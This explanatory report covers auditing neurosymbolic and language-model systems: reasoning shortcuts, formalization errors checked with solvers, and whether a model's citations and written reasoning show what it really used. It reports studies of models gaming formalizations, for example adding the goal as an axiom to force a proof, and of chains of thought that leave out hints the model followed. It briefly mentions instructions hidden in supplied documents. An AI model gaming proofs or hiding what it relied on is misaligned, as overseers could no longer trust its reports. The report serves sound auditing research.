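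Separating objects is straightforward when the input comes in distinct pieces, such as images of single digits. In a street scene, developers need hand-drawn boxes or an object detector, which adds its own errors. Each network must also be tied to the right name. If each network sees one object but nothing determines which is called "pedestrian", the two names can be swapped and every decision stays correct. With some rules, separation does not prevent shortcuts. If the task is to say whether two handwritten bits differ, a network that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 is always right. Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, encode rules and constraints in a single matrix and also find that avoiding shortcuts depends greatly on how developers connect the rules to the network.

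When developers cannot remove the ambiguity, they can try to make the system report it. A method called bears trains an ensemble of networks, usually five to ten, and rewards them for learning different mappings. One network might output "red light" for every hazard and another "pedestrian". For an image of a pedestrian, their averaged output gives each symbol a probability of 0.5, which warns the auditor that the training data don't distinguish the two. The networks agree on symbols that have only one possible meaning, so developers can focus their labelling on the doubtful ones.

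Training penalizes an ordinary network for expressing this doubt. If the network outputs 0.5 for each symbol and the reasoner treats the two as independent, the probability of stopping is only 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, although the car should certainly stop. The penalty pushes the network towards a confident choice, which may be wrong. The ensemble avoids the penalty because each member is confident on its own and concludes that the car should stop. However, agreement between networks is weaker evidence than disagreement, since they may all have learned the same shortcut.

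### Checking the rules with a constraint solver

Developers can look for shortcuts before training. The tool countrss, by Bortolotti and colleagues, estimates how many mappings fit a set of rules and training examples. With three yes-or-no symbols that the network processes separately, the rule "all three are true" leaves 6 mappings, one for each order of the symbols. The rule "an odd number are true" leaves 24, because flipping the values of any two symbols doesn't change the answer. If the training data contain only one example, the second rule leaves 192.

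Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, ask the simpler question of whether more than one mapping fits. Their method has three steps:

1. Write the task's rules as constraints on what each of the network's outputs can mean.
2. Confirm that the intended meanings satisfy the constraints, then exclude them.
3. Ask an answer set solver for any other solution. If there is none, the rules leave only the intended mapping.

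In the paper's introductory example, a network has to learn the digits 0 to 3 knowing only that the images of 0 and 3 add up to 3, and so do the images of 1 and 2. If every image gets a different digit, eight mappings from images to digits fit both sums. A repair procedure then "pins" outputs by adding their intended meanings as constraints. Pinning the image of 1 leaves two mappings, and pinning the image of 0 as well leaves one.

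The researchers applied the check and the repair to eight rsbench tasks, including these six. They stopped counting at 10,000:

| Task | Outputs | Other mappings | Other mappings, one-to-one only | Pins needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, digits 0 to 4 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Addition, even or odd digits | 10 | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Coloured shapes (Kandinsky) | 8 | 10,000 or more | 3,455 | 8 |
| 3D objects (CLE4EVR) | 8 | 10,000 or more | 5,759 | Repair failed |
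| Real driving (BDD-OIA) | 21 | 10,000 or more | 10,000 or more | 21 |
| Synthetic driving (SDD-OIA) | 21 | 10,000 or more | 10,000 or more | Repair failed |

Each check took about half a second or less. For the tasks with shapes, objects and driving, the researchers used only two to eight invented samples, so full training sets would rule out some of the mappings they found. Checks on larger tasks may take longer, because deciding that no second mapping exists is coNP-complete, and no known algorithm for such problems is fast in every case.

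The one-to-one column assumes that a network never gives two different things the same name, so the check does not consider a network that outputs "red light" for both pedestrians and red lights. The first addition task passes only under this assumption. An auditor should ask for the version of the check that does not make it.

The repair results are less useful than the check. For real driving, the procedure pinned all 21 outputs, which in effect meant specifying every meaning by hand. A pin is also only a line in the formal model, so developers still need labelled images to make the network's outputs match it. The two failures are hard to explain, because the procedure as described pins a new output at each step and should finish within 8 or 21 steps. Takemura and colleagues attribute the failure on synthetic driving to weak constraints that leave too many mappings after each pin.

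Xu also criticizes the work's use of symmetries to explain how alternative mappings are related. The definition of a symmetry assumes that all outputs take values from one shared set, but the object task has separate sets for colour, shape, material and size. If an analyst pads these sets to the same length, 90.91% of pairs of mappings seem to have no symmetry connecting them, but the figure is 0% if each attribute keeps its own set. An analyst's choices in formalizing a task can therefore change the result, so an auditor should see the encoding as well as the verdict. This problem doesn't undermine the search for a second mapping, which needs only the constraints.

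### Whether pixel-level explanations expose a shortcut

When the log contains "red light" but the image shows a pedestrian in the road and no traffic light, an auditor can see the error without knowing which pixels mattered. Pixel-level explanations could help more when the image shows both a pedestrian and a red light. "Red light" is then correct, and the highlighted pixels might be the only evidence that the network was responding to the pedestrian.

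Explanations might also hide a symbol that doesn't match its name. Suppose the network outputs "red light" for either a person or a red lamp. In an image with both, the pixels of either one may be enough to guarantee the label. A hierarchical explanation returns one such set of pixels, and the order in which the program tests the pixels determines which one. If it returns the lamp, the explanation is formally correct and the auditor sees nothing wrong. To find the error, the auditor would have to ask for several explanations, or edit the lamp out of the image and check whether the score for "red light" stays high.

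Some shortcuts involve no suspicious pixels for an explanation to highlight. A network that reads every 4 as a 3 may rely on the strokes that make up the 4 and simply give them the wrong name. Another network might detect pedestrians partly by the zebra crossing under their feet. Highlighted stripes would be a useful clue, but an auditor could easily accept them as part of the scene. Pixel-level explanations are therefore a reasonable way to look for shortcuts, but one that looks clean is weak evidence that there are none. Studying the network's internal circuits, as Marra and colleagues suggest, could in principle reveal that one internal feature responds to two different hazards.

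### What an owner would have to show

How much evidence an owner should provide about what the symbols mean depends on how people use them. Marconato and colleagues point out that shortcuts do no harm if people need only accurate decisions that comply with the original rules. Some confusions may also be acceptable, such as between two kinds of obstacle that always require the same action. If the owner offers derivations as explanations, relies on constraint checks or reuses the network under new rules, the owner needs separate evidence that the relevant symbols mean what they are called.

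The owner of the car should be able to produce four things:

- **The result of a mapping check**, without the one-to-one assumption, together with the combinations of symbols that appeared in training. If several mappings fit, the owner should say which symbols they affect and what labels or design choices exclude them.
- **Error rates for each symbol**, measured on labelled images that played no part in training. These should include combinations that separate the symbols, such as a pedestrian at a green light.
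- **A leakage test**, comparing decisions made from the original scores with decisions made from rounded ones.
- **A test under changed rules**, such as the ambulance rule, in which a confusion between symbols would lead to a wrong action.

The labelled test is practical for a few important symbols. If the network correctly identifies the pedestrian in all of 300 randomly chosen frames that contain one, the owner can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 1% of pedestrians in footage of that kind. The owner needs a new sample for footage from another city, and also after retraining, because the retrained network may have learned a different one of the 27 mappings.

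## Whether the formal problem matches the request

When a language model writes the input for a solver, it chooses the rules as well as the names of the symbols, and the solver may then answer a question nobody asked. Suppose an airline's policy grants a refund for a delay of at least 5 hours, and a customer's flight was exactly 5 hours late. The model formalizes the policy with a slightly wrong comparison:

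```
policy        refund if delay ≥ 5
formalized    refund if delay > 5
fact          delay = 5
```

The solver finds that a refund does not follow. Its certificate is a case with a 5-hour delay and no refund that still satisfies the formalized rule, and an independent checker accepts it. The customer loses the refund even though the solver and the checker both worked correctly.

### Formalizing, deciding and reporting

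The design dates from 2023. In *Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023), a language model formalizes the problem, a solver decides it, and either a fixed rule or a language model reports the result in ordinary language. On five sets of logic problems, Logic-LM improved performance by an average of 39.2% over ordinary prompting and 18.4% over step-by-step prompting. In *LINC* (2023), a language model translates the problem into first-order logic and a theorem prover decides it. In *SatLM* (2023), the model writes a specification in Python syntax for a solver.

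Pan and colleagues argue for the design on the grounds that a solver follows its rules exactly, so the reasoning is guaranteed to be faithful as long as the formalization is correct. But a certificate covers only the deciding step, not the translation of the customer's request into a formal problem or the sentence the customer reads. Mathematicians have the same problem with machine-checked proofs, as Buzzard's count of mismatched Lean theorems showed. This problem is a central theme of *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of formal mathematics.

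Logic-LM uses the solver's error messages to correct its translations, but these messages only flag formulas that the solver cannot run, not formulas that mean the wrong thing. One of Pan and colleagues' examples is the sentence "The blue book is to the right of the yellow book". With positions numbered from the left, the correct constraint is blue > yellow. If the model wrote blue < yellow, which puts the blue book to the left of the yellow one, the solver would return no error because it can still run the constraint.

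*SatLM* writes the original sentence as a comment beside each formula. This improved the translations and lets an auditor compare the two line by line.

### Kinds of formalization error

Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, sort formalization errors into four groups. For the rule "If a pedestrian is ahead, the car must stop", they might look like this:

| Kind of error | What the model writes | Result |
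|---|---|---|
| Mistranslation | If the car must stop, a pedestrian is ahead | A pedestrian no longer implies a stop |
| Fabrication | The rule, plus an invented fact: "The car must stop" | The conclusion follows whatever is ahead |
| Omission | The car must stop (the condition is missing) | The car must stop on an empty road |
| Contradiction | The rule, plus "A pedestrian is ahead" and "No pedestrian is ahead" | Every statement follows, including false ones |

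Some translation errors block a proof, which at least gives someone a reason to look for the problem. Others allow a proof that a faithful translation would not. Kim and colleagues call the second kind "formalization gaming" and define it only by its outcome, so the term applies whether or not the model intended it.

### Two models under pressure to find a proof

Kim and colleagues tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, both released in 2025, on 303 logic problems. Each problem gives premises in English and asks whether a conclusion is true, false or, in one of the two data sets, uncertain. The models had to write the premises as axioms in Lean, state the conclusion as a theorem and prove or refute it. They could revise their code if it did not compile.

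In the single-pass version, a model did all of this at once. In some runs it could choose its answer. In others, the prompt told it to prove a specified answer, once "true" and once "false", and some of these prompts hinted that a literal translation might not be enough. A faithful set of axioms should not support both answers, so a model that proved both had changed the problem in at least one run.

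Between 87% and 99% of the single-pass outputs compiled, and the researchers found no systematic gaming. When the specified answer was wrong, the models usually reported failure instead of forcing a proof. When the models could choose the answer themselves, 94–98% of their "true" and "false" answers were correct.

The evidence about the remaining errors is less clear. Kim and colleagues had another language model judge 124 wrong answers, and it rated the formalization as faithful in 95 of them. Since a valid proof from a faithful formalization should give the right answer, these 95 cases must include faulty or ambiguous problems, translation errors the judge missed, or final answers that did not match the proof. The researchers found eight problems with contradictory premises or a wrong label. They also checked 50 of the judge's verdicts by hand and found six in which it had missed an error.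 The hint seems to have had some effect too, since the judge rated the formalization as unfaithful in 35% of the errors with the hint and 16% of those without it, though the numbers are small.

In the two-stage version, the model first wrote the axioms and the theorem. In a second call, it received the original English and this formalization, which it was told not to change, and had to write the proof. Separating the steps lowered accuracy to 59–76%, from 70–87% in a single pass with a free choice of answer.

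GPT-5 added axioms during the second stage in 107 of 909 runs. The researchers set aside two of these because the problems were faulty. In 59 of the other 105, the model added the conclusion itself as an axiom. In another 17 it added common knowledge that the premises did not state, in 13 it added something invented, and in 12 it created a contradiction. The additions tended to come after failed attempts at a proof. A program could easily detect them by comparing the axioms from the two stages.

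DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the axioms in the second stage. It made its errors in the first stage, when it mistranslated premises, so comparing the stages did not reveal them.

One problem shows both patterns. A premise states that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most medals in the last summer Olympics. A proof needs a linking rule, that a country which won the most medals at a place also won the most at the event held there. In simplified form, the two models wrote:

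```
GPT-5         premise:  won_most_at_place(US, Tokyo)
              goal:     won_most_at_event(US, last_olympics)

DeepSeek-R1   premise:  won_most(US, last_olympics)
              goal:     won_most(US, last_olympics)
```

GPT-5 translated the premise correctly but could not prove the goal, and then added the goal as an axiom instead of the linking rule. The proof compiled, but GPT-5 answered "uncertain" and acknowledged that the axiom was not legitimate. DeepSeek-R1 read the premise as a statement about the event, although it had noted in its reasoning that this would make the theorem trivial. The resulting premise and goal are identical, so the proof takes one step.

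DeepSeek-R1's answer, "true", was correct, and the judge did not object to the formalization. An auditor with only the answer and the proof would probably prefer DeepSeek-R1's work to GPT-5's. The auditor could expose the difference by deleting every axiom about where the games took place. DeepSeek-R1's conclusion would still follow, although in the English version it depends on Tokyo having been the host.

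### Translating back and comparing

Checking a formalization is hard because there is usually no correct version to compare it with. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) describes a check that doesn't need one. A language model formalizes a rule, translates the formula back into English, and then formalizes that English without access to the original. A solver then checks whether the two formulas are equivalent by looking for a situation in which they differ.

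Suppose a traffic rule requires drivers to stop for a school bus unless it is on a separate roadway. An error can have quite different effects depending on where it occurs:

| Error | First formula | English version | Second formula | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | bus and not separate → stop | Stop for a school bus unless it is on a separate roadway | bus and not separate → stop | Pass |
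| First formula drops the exception | bus → stop | Stop for a school bus | bus → stop | Pass, wrongly |
| English version drops the exception | bus and not separate → stop | Stop for a school bus | bus → stop | Fail, although the first formula is right |

Amrollahi and colleagues tested the method on 150 rules from the Texas Transportation Code and 77 from the Texas Parks and Wildlife Code, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. At first, between 45% and 67% of rules passed, depending on the model and the legal code. The researchers then had a model find the first incorrect step and rewrite it, up to three times per rule, which raised the pass rates to 79–86%. GPT-5.2 diagnosed errors poorly and picked the first step almost every time. When Claude diagnosed GPT-5.2's errors, 91% of the traffic rules and 95% of the wildlife rules passed.

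A system that keeps rewriting until two formulas agree might reach agreement without preserving the meaning. To test this, the researchers used a separate, smaller language model to compare each original rule with its English reconstruction. Among the traffic rules that passed with Claude, this model rated 7.5% of the reconstructions as unrelated or contradictory before the repairs and 9.4% afterwards. For the wildlife rules, the figures were 25.0% and 24.2%. The repairs therefore do not seem to have made the formulas agree by changing the rules' meaning, although the smaller model is unreliable on legal text.

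One of the researchers also judged 25 formalizations without knowing which had passed the check. Of the 14 that passed, 13 were faithful and one had a minor flaw. Of the 11 that failed, eight were also faithful. On this very small sample, a pass is reassuring, and a failure is mostly a reason to recheck the formalization. The check also cannot detect an omission that both formulas share, as in the second row of the table.

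### Amazon's policy checks

Another remedy is to have several models translate the same text independently and let a solver compare the results. Amazon sells a service that does this, called Automated Reasoning checks, which An, Bayless and colleagues describe in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. A company uploads a policy document, and language models turn it into variables and logical rules, which the company's experts can correct. Later, when a chatbot answers a customer's question, the service checks the answer against the rules:

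1. Three language models each translate the question and answer into premises and a conclusion.
2. A solver compares the translations. By default, all three must agree, or the service reports the text as ambiguous.
3. The solver tests whether the policy and the premises imply the conclusion, contradict it or leave it open.

In one example, a senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough to visit a park in the low season, and the chatbot says no. The usual calculation gives the same answer. A 40% discount reduces the $37.50 low-season fee to $22.50, a $10 processing fee raises it to $32.50, and 10% tax brings the total to $35.75.

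But the policy also lets visitors pay part of the fee with credits, which cost $0.60 per dollar of value. Using credits lowers the discount to 25%, which makes the fee $38.13 including processing. Paying $15 of that in credits costs $9, so the total with tax is $35.34. The service therefore reports that the chatbot's answer does not follow from the policy, and gives one scenario in which the visitor can enter and another in which they cannot. The researchers also asked two Claude models to check the answer, and both accepted it.

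An and colleagues tested the service on 563 question-and-answer pairs about policy documents, three times each, with policies that no person had corrected. Of the 1,689 decisions, 1,131 concerned valid answers and 558 concerned answers that the service should not have approved:

| Method | Valid answers approved | Wrong approvals | Share of approvals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, all three translations agree | 169 | 10 | 5.6% |
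| Amazon, two of three agree | 191 | 14 | 6.8% |
| Amazon, one translation | 317 | 27 | 7.8% |
| Language-model judge, three votes agree | 366 | 30 | 7.6% |
| *LINC* | 75 | 1 | 1.3% |

The researchers' headline figure is 99.4% "soundness": 10 of all 1,689 decisions, or 0.6%, were wrong approvals. A service that never approved anything would score 100%. An and colleagues chose this measure because companies that run chatbots want to know how likely any given request is to receive a wrong approval, and it does measure that. An auditor looking at an approved answer needs the share of approvals that are wrong, which is about 1 in 18 (last column). The service approved 1.8% of bad answers (the false positive rate).

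Requiring agreement reduced wrong approvals from 27 to 10, but it also removed almost half of the correct approvals. The service approved only 14.9% of the valid answers. The rest would go back to the chatbot for revision or on to a person, which a bank could reasonably accept but a shop would probably find irritating. *LINC* made even fewer wrong approvals, but it could not formalize the text in 696 cases. The researchers produced most of the bad answers mechanically, for instance by removing a condition from a correct answer, so the rates may differ for real chatbot mistakes.

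Agreement between translations does not help if the policy was formalized badly. In a case study of Ryanair's refund policy, one rule denied refunds to anyone who did not travel on a flight that operated. A later passage made an exception for passengers who were denied boarding by the airline, but the formalization turned the two passages into contradictory rules. A test question about such a passenger revealed the conflict, and the service identified both rules.

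Other problems were in the policy's own wording. The policy offers refunds for delays of at least 5 hours but does not make clear whether a passenger who took the delayed flight still qualifies. Someone at the airline has to decide this, because no translation can settle it. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) describes VERIMED, a system that looks for such ambiguity. It formalizes each requirement for a medical device several times and treats disagreement among the versions as a sign that the requirement is ambiguous.

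Correcting the Ryanair rules took several person-hours. It reduced the wrong approvals from two to none and raised the share of valid answers approved from 25% to 45.5%. However, the test included only 18 bad answers, so a true error rate as high as 15% could still have produced no wrong approvals. The reviewers had also used about two thirds of the test questions while making their corrections.

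### Statements that are true for no good reason

A statement is vacuous if it holds for a reason unrelated to its content. The drug company's rule "if severity is SEVERE, notify the regulator" would be vacuous, because the permitted labels are MINOR, MAJOR and CRITICAL. No case could break the rule, so every check of it would pass.

A theorem can be vacuous because its assumptions contradict each other. *Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) tests for this by replacing the theorem's conclusion with an arbitrary statement and running the same proof again. If the proof still works, it never depended on the conclusion, most likely because the assumptions are contradictory.

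They introduced the test after a mistake in their own work. A reference book lists the zeros of a function by distance from the origin, but the Lean translation ordered them by horizontal position. No such list can exist, because there are always more zeros closer to the vertical axis. The assumptions were therefore contradictory, and any statement could be proved from them. The proof compiled, and every language-model judge in the comparison accepted the translation.

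Mei and Douglas combined this test with language-model review and a numerical check, which evaluates a formula at sample points. On a set of 471 statements, mostly about special functions, 4.8% of the statements their method accepted were wrong, compared with 15.7% when GPT-5.5 was the only judge. But their method also flagged 45% of the correct statements, compared with 18% for GPT-5.5. On two other data sets, the method's error rate was again the lowest, at 1.9% and 9.2%. The numerical check also found errors in the sources, including a false theorem that a model had translated into Lean perfectly.

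Similar tests are possible for rules that govern AI agents. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes a system that turns an agent's written instructions into formal permissions. A program rejects policies that are contradictory or vacuous, and a language model compares the rest with the original instructions. The program's check is more reliable, but only the language model's comparison tests whether a consistent policy is the one the author wanted.

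### What reviewers need to see

All these checks miss some errors, and Amrollahi and colleagues advise against using a formalization in a safety-critical system without an expert's review, even if it passes. Reading formulas is slow and few policy owners can do it, so Amazon's service also displays its rules in structured English generated from fixed templates.

Reviewers may find it easier to judge a policy by the requests it allows than by its text. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, built a tool that summarizes which requests a cloud-computing policy allows. In their user study, the summaries raised reviewers' accuracy from 39% to 93% on the hardest part of reviewing a policy change. Vatsa and colleagues also found that language models explained such policies fluently but not precisely enough to rely on.

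### Putting the result into words

Users can easily misread a solver's output, even when the formalization and the verdict are both correct. For example, to prove that a car always stops for pedestrians, a system has the solver search for a case in which the car does not stop. The answer "unsatisfiable" means that no such case exists and the proof succeeded, but a user could take it to mean that the proof failed.

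*Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates* (Rodriguez, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) measured how accurately language models describe certificates, using 420 certificates about financial compliance processes, such as a sequence of steps that leads from opening an account to a sanctions check. One model explained the certificate in English, a second rebuilt the certificate from the explanation alone, and a program compared the result with the original. The best of 16 model pairings used Claude Opus 4.5 in both roles, and 76.1% of its rebuilt certificates contained no wrong facts. Typical errors were misspelled step names, steps missing from long lists, and steps assigned to the wrong part of a proof.

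The remaining 23.9% may include good explanations that the second model misread, so it is not the error rate of the explanations. An incomplete explanation can also pass if the rebuilt certificate contains nothing false.

A small network that the researchers trained for the task, which copies step names directly from the certificate, reached 90.0%. For many certificates, however, the system produced 37 versions and kept the one that scored best on the round trip, while the language models had one attempt. With a single setting for all certificates, the small network reached only 61.7%.

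More seriously, a correct verdict can reach the user reversed, as Huang and Deng (2026) found in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*.

When the answer is yes or no, ordinary code should turn the solver's verdict into a fixed sentence and print it, without passing it through a language model. Logic-LM already did this for its simplest answers. A language model can still add an explanation underneath, clearly separated from the verdict. For the customer whose flight was 5 hours late, the software could print "Refund: does not follow from the rules", then use a template to print the rule the solver applied, "refund if the delay is more than 5 hours". The verdict would still be wrong, but the customer could compare the printed rule with the airline's policy and see why.

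## Whether a language model's stated evidence is what it used

Checking the printed rule was useful to the airline's customer because the solver had applied it. A language model produces no comparable record. When it classifies a contaminated delivery as MAJOR and cites a laboratory report, the citation is more output from the same network and may not describe how the network reached the label.

Suppose the software puts three documents in the prompt. A laboratory report states that the material contains no particles. An inspection report states that there were particles on the outer bag but none in the material. The third document records an earlier case from the same supplier, which staff classified as MAJOR. Under the company's procedure, particles in the material make a case CRITICAL, and the choice between MINOR and MAJOR is a matter of judgment. The model answers MAJOR and cites only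 the laboratory report. An auditor then removes one document at a time and reruns the model:

| Document | Supplied | Cited | Supports MAJOR | Label without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory report | Yes | Yes | Over CRITICAL, but not over MINOR | MAJOR |
| Inspection report | Yes | No | Over CRITICAL, but not over MINOR | MAJOR |
| Earlier case | Yes | No | Over MINOR, as a precedent | MINOR |

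The software's log shows which documents the model was given, and the answer shows which ones it cited. Anyone who reads the documents can judge whether they support the label. Only the last column is evidence about what produced the label.

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software finds documents and adds them to the model's prompt. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation faithful only if the software supplied the document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on the statement. A document can meet either of the last two conditions without meeting the other. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that misreads a passage and, as a result, writes something false that no document supports.

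### Citations that follow the wording

A model may already have an answer from its training and then cite whichever document seems to fit. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization and report it for up to 57% of citations in their experiment.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a control. A model answered a question from five passages. The researchers then copied four words of its answer into a passage it had not cited and asked the question again. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker and cited an article about Ledger. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary.

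For a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the share of citations that moved in this way was 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% on three sets of Wikipedia-based questions, and 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. Three versions of the model trained further with rewards for correct answers did no better. The experiment could detect a change of about seven percentage points, so it rules out a large improvement but not a small one.

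When the researchers planted the words in a passage that the answer already cited for another sentence, the model cited that passage somewhere in 79–90% of the new answers. That figure is misleading on its own, because in the control, without the planted words, the model had cited the passage every time. Wallat and colleagues reported their rates without such a control and used a much larger model, so their 57% is not directly comparable with the new figures.

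A citation that moves shows that a few matching words can determine which source the model cites. But the model may still have used the Ledger article the first time, so Khan and Bhuyan's description of these citations as unfaithful is somewhat stronger than the test supports.

### Planted hints in written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In a log, this text can look like a derivation. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) found that 16 of 42 medical AI papers treated chains of thought as a way to make a model interpretable.

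Turpin, Michael and colleagues raised the main doubt in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to the essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, they compared similar questions that differed in a biasing feature. The feature changed the models' answers but did not appear in their written reasoning. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to models trained to reason at length.

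Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, describe the usual form of the test:

1. Ask a question and record the model's answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B".
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

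They ran it on three small open models. In at least 80% of the switches, the reasoning did not mention the hint, which they say is consistent with the earlier findings.

*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) reports a larger test, which covered 11 models in December 2025. The models mentioned the hint in 20.7% of 1,908 runs, with rates of 2.0% for GPT-5.2 and 48.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These rates may not hold for models released in 2026. They also include runs in which the model did not follow the hint, where omitting it need not mislead anyone. The program that counted mentions accepted phrases as general as "I see that", so it may have counted some responses that did not mention the hint. The 20.7% is therefore a poor estimate of how often models disclose evidence they used.

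Mehta's attempts to increase disclosure are more useful to an auditor. Telling the models that someone was monitoring their reasoning raised the disclosure rate only to 21.8%, an increase that could be due to chance. Telling them to look for hints and report them raised it to 100%, but models given the same instruction also reported a hint in 68.2% of runs where the question contained none. If a company asks its model to list everything that influenced a severity label, it may get a longer list that is no more accurate.

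Written reasoning can also be unreliable when the prompt contains no planted hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) reports that models sometimes gave coherent arguments for answering "yes" to both "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" when asked the two questions separately.

### When the task needs written reasoning

A model can easily use a professor's suggested answer without writing anything down. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) argues that written reasoning is more informative to an observer when the model needs it to do the task. METR, which evaluates AI models, chose mathematics questions that the models had failed in all ten attempts and added clues about the answers. A model that answered correctly with a clue had almost certainly used it. Some clues stated the answer, while others required the model to do a calculation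 or solve a riddle.

In 21,272 runs, the clue was too complex for the model to use without writing out its reasoning. METR found only three of these runs in which the model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue. This standard is generous, because a model that works through the clue "7 + 8 × 2" passes even if it claims that the numbers came from a dream. The models did not reliably meet the stricter standard of mentioning the clue, even when the clue was complex. METR also used an unnatural prompt to make the models use the clues, and tested only three models from 2025.

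In the severity case, copying MAJOR from an earlier record requires no calculation, so the model could easily do it without mentioning the record. If the label depended on adding up contaminated bags across a dozen reports, the written reasoning would be more likely to include the sum. An auditor could check the sum but should still be cautious about the stated source of the numbers.

Zaman and Srivastava object to hint tests for a different reason, which is that reasoning can be incomplete without being false. They gave a model the original question along with reasoning that it had written under the influence of a hint but that did not mention the hint. Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 0.10 with reasoning written without the hint and 0.35 with reasoning written with it. The reasoning must account for the increase of 0.25, because the hint is no longer in the prompt. They found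 effects of this kind in all three small models. The reasoning had helped to produce the answer and was not just a justification added afterwards.

They also sampled many answers to each question. For one model, the chance that at least one of 16 samples would mention the professor's hint was close to 90%. For hints in the form of metadata or marked answer options, extra samples made little difference. The first result is a fair objection to calling every omission unfaithful, but it is of limited help to an auditor because the log contains only one answer. If that answer leaves out the document that determined the label, the reader is misled whether the omission counts as unfaithful or merely incomplete.

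### Removing and altering documents

An auditor can test the model's stated evidence by changing the prompt and running the model again. Removing documents one at a time takes one run per document plus the original, or 11 runs for ten documents. In *ProvenAI*, Faizan and Alharthi (2026) built a system that does this and compares the results with the citations. The removal test takes little compute for a single disputed decision, but they turned it off for their full evaluation of 7,405 questions because it would have required about ten times as much compute.

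In the severity case, the auditor can conclude that the label depended on the earlier case, because the same model with the same settings would have answered MINOR given only the other two documents. The citation therefore omitted a document that affected the label. MAJOR may still be right, since the company supplied earlier cases as precedents. It also remains unclear which part of the earlier case's record influenced the model. To find out, the auditor can change only the recorded severity from MAJOR to MINOR and check whether the label also changes to MINOR.

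The test needs two controls. Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, so the auditor should repeat the original run several times. Any edit may also change the answer, so the auditor should replace the earlier case with an irrelevant record of similar length. If the replacement also changes the label from MAJOR to MINOR, the label depended on something in the earlier case and not just on the prompt's length. If the label stays MAJOR, the auditor should suspect that the removal changed it for some other reason.

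The result for the laboratory report is harder to interpret. Its removal might have lowered the probability of MAJOR from 0.9 to 0.6 without changing the label. Faizan and Alharthi accordingly warn that their "low influence" verdict does not certify that a document had no effect. The inspection report also contains the same finding. With three documents, the auditor can test all eight combinations:

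| Documents in the prompt | Label |
|---|---|
| All three | MAJOR |
| Inspection report and earlier case | MAJOR |
| Laboratory report and earlier case | MAJOR |
| Laboratory and inspection reports | MINOR |
| Laboratory report only | MINOR |
| Inspection report only | MINOR |
| Earlier case only | CRITICAL |
| None | CRITICAL |

With both reports removed, nothing rules out particles in the material, and the label becomes CRITICAL. The model's answer therefore depended on the finding that the material was clean, but not on either report alone. An auditor who removed only one document at a time might have wrongly concluded that the model disregarded the laboratory's finding. The full table also shows that the label was MAJOR rather than CRITICAL because of the finding in both reports, and MAJOR rather than MINOR because of the earlier case.

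No combination reveals which report the model relied on when it had both. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) make this point about long documents in *One Fact, Many Places*, since a chart and a sentence often give the same number. They covered the passage that a test set listed as the evidence for an answer, and then covered every copy of the fact they had found. In four models, 41–56% of the correct answers stayed correct when the listed passage was covered but not when all the known copies were. The figure for the newest model, GPT-6.1 Sol, was 41%.

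Those percentages come from only 25 to 32 answers per model, all to questions with a copy in the prompt. In a separate sample of questions about long documents, Yuan and colleagues found such copies for about one question in five. Copies were more common in financial reports, where they found them for 14 of 26 questions. Quality records, which repeat findings in summaries and follow-up reports, may resemble the financial reports more than the average document. Searching for copies automatically only partly solves the problem, because the researchers' program found about 55% of the pages that contained one.

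### Scoring each passage

Testing every combination of ten documents takes 1,024 runs, and an auditor may want to examine sentences instead of whole documents. ContextCite estimates the effects from a sample:

1. It removes a random selection of sentences and records how probable the original answer still is.
2. It repeats this with other random selections.
3. It fits a weighted sum that predicts the probability, on a logarithmic scale, from the sentences that remain. The fitting method pushes most weights to zero.
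4. It uses each sentence's weight as its score.

In one example, 32 runs were enough to score 98 sentences. The method requires access to the model's output probabilities. Its scores are estimates, so an auditor should confirm a high score by removing the sentence. The method can also help find tampered documents. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid instructions to the model in the supplied text, the hidden instructions received the highest score more than 95% of the time.

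Redundant evidence lowers these scores without reducing them to 0. In the severity case, if CRITICAL counts as 0 and every other label as 1, removing either report alone has no effect, so a one-at-a-time test gives both a score of 0. A weighted sum fitted to all eight runs gives each report 0.5. This detects the finding's effect, but each report seems only half as important as it would if it were the only one with that finding. Yuan and colleagues observed this with ContextCite. Passages with copies elsewhere scored about a third as much as passages without copies, while all the copies together scored about as much as one unique passage.

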